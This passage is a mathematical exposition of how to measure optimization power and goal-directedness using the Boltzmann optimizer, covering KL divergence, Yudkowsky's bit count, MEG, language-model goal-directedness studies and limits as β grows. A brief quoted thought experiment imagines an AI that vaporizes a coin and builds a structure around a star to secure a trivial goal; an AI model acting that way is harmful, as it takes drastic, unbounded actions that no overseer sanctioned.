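The KL divergence avoids this problem because it depends on β and g only through their product. It is also common in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it is used to track how far training has moved a language model from a reference model. But the KL divergence doesn't show whether the movement is toward better outcomes, so a controller that always crashes the trains is 2 bits from the base distribution, the same as one that always sends both straight.

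Yudkowsky proposed a measure that does take account of direction, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires only a ranking of outcomes and a base distribution. If the agent achieves outcome x, its score is

bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome drawn from p is at least as good as x).

The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, since a random draw does at least that well a quarter of the time. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. At the junction, sending both trains straight scores 2 bits and a crash scores 0.

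We can compare the measures on 1,024 equally likely options, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. Yudkowsky's count gives the best option 10 bits and every other option 0.

| β | Probability of the best option | KL divergence from base (bits) | Average of Yudkowsky's count (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 12.7% | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 51.7% | 4.18 | 5.17 |
| 10 | 95.6% | 9.29 | 9.56 |
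| 20 | 99.9998% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The KL divergence can never exceed 10 bits here, however large β becomes. In general, its maximum is minus the logarithm of the base probability of the best options, so the KL divergence depends on the problem as much as on the agent. With a continuum of options, it can grow without limit. Near its maximum, the KL divergence is a poor measure of reliability. As β rises from 20 to 40, the chance of missing the best option falls from two in a million to about four in a quadrillion, yet the KL divergence barely changes. β is more informative about very rare failures, provided that the utility scale is fixed.

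The ceiling also applies to Yudkowsky's count, so a powerful optimizer can get a low score. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. It scores only about 1 bit, because a fair coin would have avoided heads half the time anyway.

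Because the count uses only a ranking, it also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a replacement that uses utilities but doesn't change with their scale, and doesn't find a satisfactory one. One candidate is based on the share of the base distribution's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This score doesn't change with scale, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make it arbitrarily low. Another candidate, from John Wentworth, converts utilities into a probability distribution with the softmax formula and measures bits against that distribution. The difference in bits between two actions is then the difference in their expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

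All these counts also depend on the base distribution, and people disagree about how to choose it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A sensible base distribution has to reflect this difference, but working out which outcomes are likely by default is most of the work of determining how hard a goal is to achieve.

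Even with an agreed base distribution, the total number of bits grows with use. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the same machine solves it again, the total is 6. *Optimization*, a guide to terms by Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, therefore separates amount from rate. It measures a change of state in bits and reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as physicists define power as energy per unit of time. By this definition, neither β nor the KL divergence is a power, since neither involves time. An agent that takes a year to find the best of 1,024 options can have the same β as one that takes a second.

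### Measuring goal-directedness

Yudkowsky intended his count as evidence that an optimizer is at work, with the evidence being stronger the less likely the outcome is without one. One commenter objected that the evidence also depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimizer. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though it would rarely happen by chance.

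MacDermott, Fox and colleagues build such a comparison from the Boltzmann formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Given an agent's observed behaviour and a candidate utility function, they find the β whose Boltzmann optimizer best predicts what the agent does. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much higher the average log probability of the agent's actions is under this prediction than under a uniform guess. They call the Boltzmann optimizer's behaviour soft-optimal.

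In their example, a mouse goes left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise, and the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Odds of 4 to 1 require exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log probability is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under a uniform guess, and the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If we double the utilities, the best β halves and the score stays the same.

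For a single decision, the best β is the one at which the Boltzmann optimizer has the same expected utility as the agent, and MEG is that optimizer's KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The agent's own divergence may be larger, because its behaviour can also differ from uniform in ways unrelated to the utility. For example, suppose a junction controller always makes only train 1 turn, a state worth 0.4 when the average is 0.5. Its KL divergence from uniform is 1.39 nats, but its MEG for the human utility function is only about 0.04. Because MEG allows negative β, a controller that always crashes the trains gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such behaviour a negative sign.

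The measure was tested in a small grid world where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as it acted at random more often. Optimal agents also scored lower when the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, because success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when many routes succeed. When the method was allowed to choose the utility function, the score stayed high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, which looks like a strong preference for those squares.

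That result shows how much the score depends on the choice of utility function. With a flexible enough class of utilities over an agent's own actions, every deterministic agent is maximally goal-directed, since some utility function gives the highest value to whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that the score measures the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also describe a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other plan. MEG is zero in that maze for every behaviour, which seems right for a measure of evidence. Their question about how finely to describe the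 goal is harder to answer, because a different description can change the score even if the mouse stays the same.

MEG also doesn't separate how strongly an agent pursues a goal from how able it is to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) separates the two without using the Boltzmann formula. Its score is the agent's improvement over random behaviour, divided by the improvement it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. The paper estimates those abilities by testing parts of a task separately. It tested eight language models, all since superseded, on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured the blocks less carefully during the larger task than when they only had to measure.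 A fitted β couldn't distinguish this from an inability to measure well, because it would be low in both cases.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids. Its choices became less accurate and more varied as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, so a β fitted to them would probably differ from grid to grid. In grids that contained a key but no door, 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. A Boltzmann optimizer that had a uniform base distribution and valued only reaching the exit would be no more likely to move towards the key than to make any other equally bad mistake. Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's rough internal map of the grid, and found that its actions were broadly consistent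 with that map. They argue that behaviour alone can't establish what a system is pursuing.

### Effort and intelligence

In *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, Ortega and Braun (2012) argue that β corresponds directly to computational effort. They compare a Boltzmann optimizer at a whole-number β with an agent that draws β options at random and keeps the best. They prove that, once β is large enough, the difference between the two sets of choice probabilities shrinks exponentially as β grows.

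The theorem doesn't support so strong a reading. Both agents become almost certain to choose the best option as β grows, so their probabilities must converge even if they are far apart at moderate β. Among the 1,024 options, the Boltzmann optimizer with β = 10 picks the best one 95.6% of the time. An agent that draws ten options at random finds it about 1% of the time, and would need roughly 3,200 draws to match the optimizer. The value of β also depends on the utility scale. If the best option is worth 100 instead of 1, the same optimizer has β = 0.1, which can't be a number of draws.

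The KL divergence doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it doesn't measure effort either, because the work needed to reach a distribution depends on the method. Someone who already knows which of the 1,024 options is best can choose it in one step, while someone who has to test them blindly needs hundreds of tries. Both end up 10 bits from the base distribution. *Defining optimization*, also from Dovetail, gives the example of a bottle cap, which does no search but greatly narrows where the water might end up.

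Bits don't reliably measure how difficult a problem is. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, and in the second, they must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Only two outputs satisfy the first requirement, so meeting it scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs satisfy the second, so the song scores less, even though writing a song is hard and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because people see the short program at once. A searcher that tried outputs at random and learned only whether each one passed would find the first task harder. He considers how impressive a solution is to be a separate, more complicated matter that depends on how a particular mind searches.

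The same applies to intelligence, which Yudkowsky defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A single β or number of bits describes success in one domain and leaves out efficiency and the range of domains. Another commenter imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, so he scores more bits, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

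## What happens to a finite set of options as optimization power grows?

At the railway junction, an agent with β = 50 sends both trains straight more than 99.99% of the time. Similarly, with any finite set of options, the probability of choosing one with the highest utility approaches 1 as β grows. How large β must be depends on how much higher the utility of the best options is than that of the rest, and on how rare the best options are under the base distribution.

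### The limit and how ties are split

Let g* be the highest utility of any option with positive base probability. Let M be the set of such options that reach it, and p(M) their total base probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the choice formula by exp(βg*) gives

π_β(x) = p(x) exp(−β(g* − g(x))) / [p(M) + Σ p(y) exp(−β(g* − g(y)))],

where the sum covers only the options outside M. Each of those options is worth less than g*, so its exponential shrinks to zero as β grows. There are finitely many of them, so the whole sum shrinks to zero too, and the denominator tends to p(M). An option outside M therefore ends up with probability zero, and an option in M with p(x)/p(M). *PENCIL* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, proves the case of a uniform base distribution, where the tied options get equal shares.

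If the base probabilities are unequal, the tied options keep their original odds relative to each other at every β. Suppose engineers train a language model on a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for any correct proof and 0 for anything else. Before training, the model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, a standard proof 9% of the time and an unusual proof 1% of the time. At β = 10, it is right 99.96% of the time, but the standard proof is still nine times as likely as the unusual one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that this kind of training narrows a model's range of answers by design, and gives equal rewards for correct answers as one common setting where this happens.

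This way of splitting ties is particular to the Boltzmann optimizer. The four conditions of Cross and colleagues also force all the probability onto M, but they don't determine how it is divided among the options there. Their cruder optimizer jumps straight to a single best option and gives the others in M no probability, however common they were initially.

### How fast the probability concentrates

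Take N equally likely options, with a single best one that leads the second best by Δ. Each of the other N − 1 options has odds of at most exp(−βΔ) against the best one, so the chance of missing the best option is at most (N − 1) exp(−βΔ). To keep this chance below ε, it is enough to have

β = ln((N − 1)/ε) / Δ.

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) uses this bound to replace an exact choice of the largest number in a list with a softmax. The table gives some values.

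| Chance of missing the best option | β for N = 1,000 | β for N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 11.5/Δ | 32.2/Δ |
| at most one in a million | 20.7/Δ | 41.4/Δ |

With a gap of 0.1, an agent that may miss the best option 1% of the time needs a β of about 115 for a thousand options and 322 for a trillion. A billion times as many options require less than three times the β, because the required β grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. The gap matters much more, since halving it doubles the required β.

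When the top two options are nearly equal in value, β can be large enough to make all the others negligible but still too small to separate those two. The same lemma covers this case. If the best option leads the second by δ and the rest are far behind, the best one is chosen with probability of about 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)). For δ = 0.001, that is 52% at β = 100, 73% at β = 1,000 and 99.3% at β = 5,000. At β = 100 the agent chooses almost as if the two were tied, though it loses very little by choosing the second-best.

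The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the other options sit exactly Δ below the best. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the bound can be tightened when the options are more spread out. For example, if the utilities are evenly spaced Δ apart, the weights of the lower options form a geometric series, and the chance of missing the best is below exp(−βΔ) for any N. A β of 4.6/Δ then keeps that chance to about 1%, even with a trillion options.

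*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) gives a rule that covers both cases. N(t) is the number of options whose utility is within t of the best, including the best itself. The critical scale for β is the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all positive t. The paper proves that as the list of options grows, a β far below this scale gives the best option no appreciable lead in probability over the second best, while a β far above it gives the best option nearly all the probability. The rule requires a single best option, because a tie for best makes the scale infinite.

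A large number of worse options can set this scale instead of the second-best option. Suppose one option is 0.1 below the best and a million others are 0.5 below it, with all options equally likely at the start. The second-best option alone gives a scale of ln 2/0.1, or about 7, but the million others give 27.6. At β = 20, the best option has only 2% of the probability and the second-best has less than 1%, while the million others share the rest. At β = 40, the best option has 98%.

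Hayase and Karakida developed the rule for attention, the part of a language model that uses a softmax to set how much weight each earlier piece of text gets. Engineers often raise β for longer texts, but they disagree about whether it should grow like the square root of ln N, like ln N or like (ln N)². In tests on the language model Qwen-7B-Chat with texts longer than those in its training, predictions were best when β grew like ln N to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a much smaller model that learned its own β for each length, the best-fitting power was 0.4 or 0.5. The right β in these models therefore depended on more than the number of options, as one would expect if the gaps between scores also matter.

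### When a rare group overtakes a common one

For a general base distribution, the total probability of a group matters instead of the number of options in it. Suppose a large group has base probability m₁, a smaller group has m₂, and every option in the smaller group is better by Δ. The odds of the smaller group against the larger are

(m₂/m₁) exp(βΔ).

They reach 1 to 1 at the crossover,

β* = ln(m₁/m₂) / Δ.

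The odds of the better group are exp((β − β*)Δ), so they rise from 1 to 100 when β is 4.6/Δ below the crossover β* to 100 to 1 when it is 4.6/Δ above. The rarity of the better group determines where the crossover occurs, but not the width of this range.

If the better group is a trillion times less likely at the start and its advantage is 0.1, the crossover is at β = 27.6/0.1, or about 276.

| β | Probability of the better group | Average number of choices per appearance |
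|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a trillion | a trillion |
| 100 | 0.000002% | 45 million |
| 200 | 0.05% | 2,100 |
| 230 | 1% | 104 |
| 276 | 49% | 2 |
| 322 | 99% | 1 |

A tester who watched a million choices at β = 100 would have about a 2% chance of seeing the agent choose from the better group even once. The tester couldn't predict the change from the agent's average performance either, since raising β from 100 to 200 adds only 0.00005 to expected utility, but raising it from 200 to 350 adds almost 0.1.

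If the rare group were worse by 0.1 instead of better, the agent's choice probabilities at β = 100 would differ by only about two parts in a hundred million, so no realistic number of observations would distinguish the two cases. But in the limit, the agent always chooses from the rare group if it is better and never does if it is worse. An observer who sees only the agent's choices at moderate β can therefore learn almost nothing about the limit, because those choices contain almost no information about the utility of options the agent hardly ever picks. This remains true if the rare group's advantage comes from an error in the target utility. Someone who knew p and g, however, could calculate the crossover in advance.

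With several groups, the logarithm of each group's weight is ln m + βg, a straight line in β whose slope is the group's utility. The group with the highest line is the most probable, so the lead passes to groups with higher utility as β rises. Some groups never lead. Suppose nearly all the base probability belongs to options worth 0, one part in a million to options worth 0.5, and one part in a billion to options worth 1. The best group overtakes the worst at β = 20.7, where the middle group's share peaks at 1.6%. If the best group were a million times rarer, the middle group would take the lead at β = 27.6 and lose it to the best group at β = 41.4. An observer who saw only the first switch could easily mistake the middle group for the agent's final choice.

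### The random energy model

In most problems of interest, options don't fall into a few groups with known utilities. The physicist Bernard Derrida's random energy model, introduced in 1980, has a vast number of different options and can be solved exactly. He designed it as a simplified model of a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms interact in disordered ways. In the language of utility, there are 2ⁿ equally likely options, and each option's utility is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance nσ². The utilities are drawn once, and the Boltzmann optimizer then chooses among the options.

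As n goes to infinity, the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at

β_c = √(2 ln 2) / σ.

Below this value, the agent spreads its choices over a number of options that grows exponentially with n. Above it, a few of the best options have most of the probability, a change physicists call freezing.

The explanation starts with a count of how many options are good. Kistler (2014), in *Derrida's random energy models*, shows that when n is large, the number of options with utility of at least λn, for positive λ, is roughly

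exp(n(ln 2 − λ²/(2σ²))).

The ln 2 comes from the 2ⁿ options, and the other term comes from the upper tail of the normal distribution. The exponent falls to zero at λ = σ√(2 ln 2), and almost certainly no option has a utility appreciably above that level.

The Boltzmann formula gives each option at level λ a weight of exp(βλn), so all the options near that level together have a weight of roughly

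exp(n(ln 2 − λ²/(2σ²) + βλ)).

At a higher level each option has more weight, but there are fewer options. The two effects balance at λ = βσ², where the exponent is largest, and nearly all of the agent's choices come from around this level. As β rises, the level climbs and the number of options there shrinks, until the level reaches the top of the range at β_c. There are no better options beyond that, so increasing β further only concentrates the agent's choices on the few options at the top.

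For σ = 1, the threshold is about 1.18. With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion options, and the best one is typically worth about 45. At β = 0.5, the agent's choices are worth 20 on average and are as varied as a uniform choice among some 7 billion options. The agent picks the best option roughly once in 30,000 choices.

In the two-group example, average utility hardly changed and then jumped. Here it rises in a straight line below the threshold, by nσ² for each unit of β, because the variance of utility under π_β stays constant. Above the threshold it is almost flat. Someone who measured the agent up to β = 0.5 and extended the line would predict an average utility of 80 at β = 2, far above the best option's utility.

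Even above the freezing threshold β_c, the agent doesn't always pick the best option. In *The Random Energy Model*, Malatesta (2025) calculates the probability that two independent choices by the same agent coincide. For very large n, this probability is zero below β_c and averages 1 − β_c/β above it, which gives 50% at β = 2β_c and 90% at β = 10β_c. A finite-n correction from Derrida and Mottishaw (2014), in *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach*, raises the 50% to only about 52% for n = 40. They also note that the gaps between the top few options stay about the same size as n grows, so the β needed to single out the best option is well above β_c but doesn't keep growing with n.

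The threshold is independent of n only because the spread of utilities widens as options are added. If utilities are normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation s, the threshold for N options is √(2 ln N)/s, which is 3.7/s for a thousand options and 7.4/s for a trillion. The square-root rule for attention comes from this formula. The threshold grows more slowly than the bound for equally distant rivals because good options quickly become rare towards the top of a normal distribution.

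Real options are rarely independent, since similar options tend to have similar utilities. *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy* (2026) proves that freezing also occurs in a model with correlated utilities, although the proof first selects a random subset of the options, still exponentially large. *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* (Derrida and Mottishaw, 2024) extends the results beyond the normal distribution to a broad class of continuous distributions, with a different threshold for each. When utilities can only be whole numbers, the formula for repeated choices no longer holds. Several options can then tie for the top, and an agent with a uniform base distribution divides its choices equally among them at any β.

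## Where does the probability go when the options form a continuum?

When an agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the possible speeds of a train, the probability of choosing any exact value is usually zero, so the model assigns probabilities to intervals instead. Under mild conditions, the agent's utility still approaches the highest available level as β grows. But if several options are equally good, the agent's choice among them depends on the shape of the utility function around each one, which doesn't matter when the number of options is finite.

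### Densities and the base distribution

Let each option be a point x in d-dimensional space, such as the settings of d dials, and let p(x) be the density of the base distribution. Integrating p over a region gives the region's base probability. The formula for π_β stays the same, except that it now gives a density and Z(β) is an integral. Optimization multiplies the probability of a small region around x by exp(βg(x))/Z(β), which is the density of the agent's choices relative to the base distribution.

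An agent with no preference among finitely many options can give them all equal probability. A continuum has no equivalent default, because a density that is uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another. Suppose a controller sets a train's speed on a 60 km stretch of track to anything between 30 and 120 km/h, which gives a travel time between half an hour and two hours. The chance of a speed below 60 km/h is one third if all speeds are equally likely, but two thirds if all travel times are equally likely, because trips at those speeds take between one and two hours. At any finite β, these two base distributions generally lead to different choices. An analyst who switches from speeds to times therefore has to convert the density, or the model changes.

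Using entropy hides the choice of base distribution. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) looks for the peaks of a function by maximizing its expected value plus a multiple of the entropy −∫ q(x) ln q(x) dx. This entropy depends on the coordinates, so the method in effect assumes a base distribution that is uniform in whatever coordinates the data come in. The KL divergence from p, by contrast, is the same in all coordinates.

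Replacing the continuum with a fine grid avoids densities and allows the finite result to be applied. This works at a fixed β but can fail as β → ∞. Suppose utility has two equally high peaks, one broad and one narrow. At a small distance x from the top, utility falls by x²/2 on the broad peak and by 100x²/2 on the narrow one, so the narrow peak is one tenth as wide. Suppose also that the grid points are equally likely and 0.001 apart, with one point exactly on each peak.

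| β | Share of the broad peak on the grid | Share of the broad peak in the continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 91% | 91% |
| 10⁶ | 71% | 91% |
| 10⁸ | 50% | 91% |

At β = 10⁴ both peaks cover several grid points, and the broad one covers ten times as many. By β = 10⁸ only the top point of each peak matters, and these two tied options keep their base odds of 1 to 1. A finer grid only postpones this change to a higher β. If the grid misses the top of the narrow peak by a fraction of a step, the broad peak gets all the probability as β grows. The result therefore depends on whether the modeller refines the grid before or after raising β, so they have to know whether the agent's options are discrete at that scale.

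### Laplace's principle

The most general result about the limit, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, describes the utility of the agent's choices but not where those choices lie among the options. It uses the essential supremum s, the smallest number that utility exceeds with base probability zero. The near-optimal mass m(ε) is the base probability of all options whose utility is within ε of s. By the definition of s, m(ε) is positive for every positive ε.

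*Laplace principle (large deviations theory)* gives the result in terms of a function to minimize. For utility, it becomes

(1/β) ln Z(β) → s as β → ∞.

Z(β) is at most exp(βs), and the near-optimal options alone contribute at least m(ε) exp(β(s − ε)). Taking logarithms and dividing by β puts (1/β) ln Z(β) between s − ε + ln m(ε)/β and s. As β grows, the term with m(ε) vanishes, and ε can be as small as we like, so (1/β) ln Z(β) tends to s.

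The same two estimates limit the chance of a poor choice. The probability that the agent falls short of s by ε or more is at most

exp(−βε/2) / m(ε/2),

which tends to zero for every ε. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, proves this convergence without assuming that utility is continuous or that there is a single best option.

The factor m(ε/2) matters in practice. *Under what conditions do Gibbs measures concentrate on the minimizers*, an online exposition of the theory, drops it near the end of a proof, which gives a bound of exp(−βε/2). That bound is wrong, although the limit derived from it is still correct. In the earlier example, one group of options is a trillion times rarer than the rest and better by 0.1. At β = 100, the shortened bound puts the chance of choosing a worse option at no more than 0.7%, but the agent chooses one almost every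 time.

### A single smooth peak

Suppose the highest utility g* occurs at a single point x* inside the range of options, where the base density is continuous and positive. If utility is smooth, then near x*

g(x) ≈ g* − ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*).

H is the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of g at x* with their signs reversed. In one dimension it is a single number, larger for a sharper peak. Multiplying by β and taking the exponential gives a bell curve. For large β, the agent's choices therefore approximately follow a normal distribution with mean x* and covariance matrix H⁻¹/β. In one dimension the standard deviation is 1/√(βH), so halving it requires quadrupling β.

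The same approximation gives the partition function:

Z(β) ≈ exp(βg*) p(x*) (2π/β)^(d/2) / √(det H).

The Laplace approximation is often accurate even at small β. *Laplace Approximation* tests it on factorials, since n! can be written as an integral of this kind with n in place of β. For the first five factorials, 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120, the approximation gives 0.922, 1.92, 5.84, 23.5 and 118.

The expected shortfall from g* is about d/(2β), because each of the d principal directions of the bell curve contributes 1/(2β). This estimate doesn't depend on the base density at the peak or on the peak's curvature. On a sharper peak, a given error loses more utility, but the agent makes smaller errors, and the two effects cancel.

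To keep the average shortfall to 0.01, an agent with one dial needs β = 50 and an agent with 100 dials needs β = 5,000. This fits the finite case, where the required β grows with the logarithm of the number of options. A grid with 1,000 settings for each of 100 dials has 10³⁰⁰ points, and the logarithm of that count is proportional to the number of dials. With many dials, the agent rarely does much better than its average. At β = 5,000, the agent with 100 dials comes within 0.005 of the best utility only about seven times in a million, because the region close to x* contains very little volume, even though the density is highest at x*.

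Substituting these results into KL = βE_β[g] − ln Z gives

KL(π_β ‖ p) ≈ (d/2) ln β + constant,

where the constant depends on the curvature and on p(x*). The KL divergence therefore has no ceiling here. It grows by one bit per dimension each time β quadruples, and each such step divides the expected shortfall by four.

Statisticians use the same mathematics to describe learning from data. Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, give Bayesian inference as one motivation for studying this limit. The prior distribution over a parameter corresponds to p, the average log-likelihood to g, and the number of observations to β. The spread of 1/√β then corresponds to the standard rule that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

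### Several peaks of the same height

When several smooth peaks are equally high, the partition function is the sum of one term for each peak. The factors exp(βg*) and (2π/β)^(d/2) are common to all of them and cancel, so in the limit the peak at x_i gets a share proportional to

p(x_i) / √(det H_i).

This formula goes back to *Laplace's Method Revisited* (Hwang, 1980). In one dimension with a uniform base distribution, peaks with curvatures of 1 and 100 get relative weights of 1 and 1/10, or about 91% and 9% of the probability, as in the grid example. The broader peak gets more because more options lie near its top, and these add to its probability at every finite β, however large.

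The formula gives the same shares in any coordinates, as long as the analyst converts the base density. A change of coordinates multiplies p(x_i) and √(det H_i) by the same factor, which cancels. Switching to a base distribution that is uniform in the new coordinates does change the shares. Suppose speeds of 40 and 80 km/h tie for the highest utility, with equal curvature when utility is a function of speed. If the base distribution is uniform over speeds, the agent ends up choosing each speed half the time. If it is uniform over travel times for a fixed distance, the base density over speeds is proportional to 1/v², and the agent ends up choosing the slower speed 80% of the time. Raising β doesn't remove this dependence on p.

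In many dimensions, small differences in curvature lead to very unequal shares of the probability. With 100 dials, if two peaks are equally high but one has twice the curvature of the other in every direction, the broader peak gets 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as much probability. Even if the broader peak is slightly lower, it can keep the larger share until β is large. If it is lower by 0.01 in utility, the crossover formula for finite groups gives β ≈ 3,500 as the point where the two shares are equal.

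The same weights appear in variational autoencoders, a common kind of neural network that learns to reconstruct data, such as images, from short numerical codes. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2022), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, study the probabilities that such a network assigns to the possible codes for a given image. These follow the Boltzmann formula, with minus the squared reconstruction error as utility, and β rises as the assumed noise in the image falls. If several codes reconstruct the image exactly, a code ends up with more probability if it started with more and if small changes to it alter the reconstruction less.

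### Flat peaks, kinks and edges

Many peaks don't have the rounded shape that this formula assumes. The near-optimal mass covers the other cases too, and we can often describe it by a power of ε:

m(ε) ≈ cε^λ for small ε.

The partition function Z is then approximately exp(βg*) cΓ(λ+1) β^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. So ln Z is approximately βg* − λ ln β plus a constant. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is the agent's expected utility, which therefore falls short of g* by about λ/β. The KL divergence grows like λ ln β.

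For a smooth peak in d dimensions, the options within ε of the best form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, as found earlier. The table gives other cases, all with a positive and continuous base density.

| Shape of the maximum | λ | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau with positive base probability | 0 | falls faster than 1/β |
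| Quartic peak on a line, g* − x⁴ | 1/4 | 1/(4β) |
| Smooth peak on a line, g* − x² | 1/2 | 1/(2β) |
| Kink on a line, g* − \|x\| | 1 | 1/β |
| Slope that stops at the edge of the range | 1 | 1/β |
| Corner of a d-dimensional box, with a slope in every direction | d | d/β |

Peaks at an edge are common. If utility keeps rising with a train's speed up to the legal limit, the best speed is the limit. Hasenpflug et al. and Le Minh et al. both exclude such cases by requiring every maximum to lie strictly inside the range of the base distribution. If utility levels off at the edge, the maximum is half of a smooth peak, so λ is still 1/2 but the weight is half that of a full peak. The agent still approaches the best option when the base density falls to zero there. For a smooth peak on a line with p(x) proportional to the distance from x*, λ rises from 1/2 to 1.

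Flatter peaks give smaller shortfalls but leave the agent further from the best option. At β = 10⁴ with a uniform base distribution, the average shortfall is 0.000025 for the quartic peak, 0.00005 for the smooth one and 0.0001 for the kink. The average distances from the best option are 0.049, 0.0056 and 0.0001 respectively. De Bortoli and Desolneux prove a general version for utilities of the form −‖F(x)‖^k, where F is a smooth function that is zero at the best options and satisfies a condition on its derivatives. They show that the Wasserstein distance between the agent's distribution and its limit falls at least as fast as a multiple of β^(−1/k). This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They explain that a large k makes the best options hard to tell from their neighbours. For example, a point 0.1 away loses 0.1 in utility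 if k = 1 but only 0.001 if k = 3.

When peaks with different values of λ tie for the maximum, the share of probability at the peak with the smallest λ approaches 1 as β grows. Its odds against another peak grow like β raised to the difference between their λ values, which can be very slow. For example, the odds favor a peak of the form g* − x⁴ over one of the form g* − x² by about 1.02 × β^(1/4) to 1. The x² peak still has 24% of the probability at β = 100 and 9% at β = 10,000, and only falls to 1% when β is about 88 million.

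This advantage lasts only if the heights are exactly equal. If the quartic peak is lower by 0.001, its share rises to 76% at β = 250, then falls back to half at about β = 1,900 and to 0.05% at β = 10,000, because the factor exp(−0.001β) eventually shrinks faster than any power of β grows.

In several dimensions, a peak can be flatter in some directions than in others. Bras gives a procedure for separating the directions in which utility falls with the second power of distance from those in which it falls with the fourth, sixth or eighth. The procedure can fail from the tenth power onwards unless certain cross terms vanish. A direction with power k contributes 1/k to λ. For the utility −(x² + y⁴ + xy²), the spread in x shrinks like β^(−1/2) and the spread in y like β^(−1/4), so λ is 3/4. The cross term xy² doesn't shrink relative to the other two as β grows, so the errors in x and y remain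 dependent and the limiting distribution isn't a bell curve. Ellis and Rosen (1982), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Gaussian Integrals. I. Isolated Minimum Points*, also found non-Gaussian limits at flat optima, for integrals over spaces of functions.

Some utility functions are flatter at their peak than any power of x. For example, all derivatives of exp(−1/x²) vanish at zero. If utility is −exp(−1/x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, the near-optimal mass shrinks only like 1/√(ln(1/ε)). The agent's choices spread over a distance of about 1/√(ln β) on either side of the best option, which is 0.27 at β = 10⁶ and still 0.19 at β = 10¹². By then its expected shortfall in utility is tiny, even though its choices have moved little closer to the best option.

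### Curves and surfaces of best options

The best options can also form a curve or surface. If two dials control the same pipe and only the total flow matters, every pair of settings with the right total is equally good. The agent then has to be accurate only in the directions that lead away from the set of best options. If there are c such directions and utility curves downwards in each, λ is c/2. With three dials, λ is 1/2 for a surface of best options, 1 for a curve and 3/2 for an isolated point. The probability near a surface therefore grows like √β relative to the probability near an equally good curve, and the same holds for a curve relative to an equally good point. Hwang's 1980 theorem covers this case and shows that the limiting distribution lies entirely on the highest-dimensional parts of the set of best options.

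De Bortoli and Desolneux also ask how large β must be to bring the average shortfall down to ε. If the utility is minus the squared error in r independent equations, and there are at least r dials, β must be about r/(2ε). This value doesn't depend on the number of dials or the base density, as long as that density is positive on the set of solutions.

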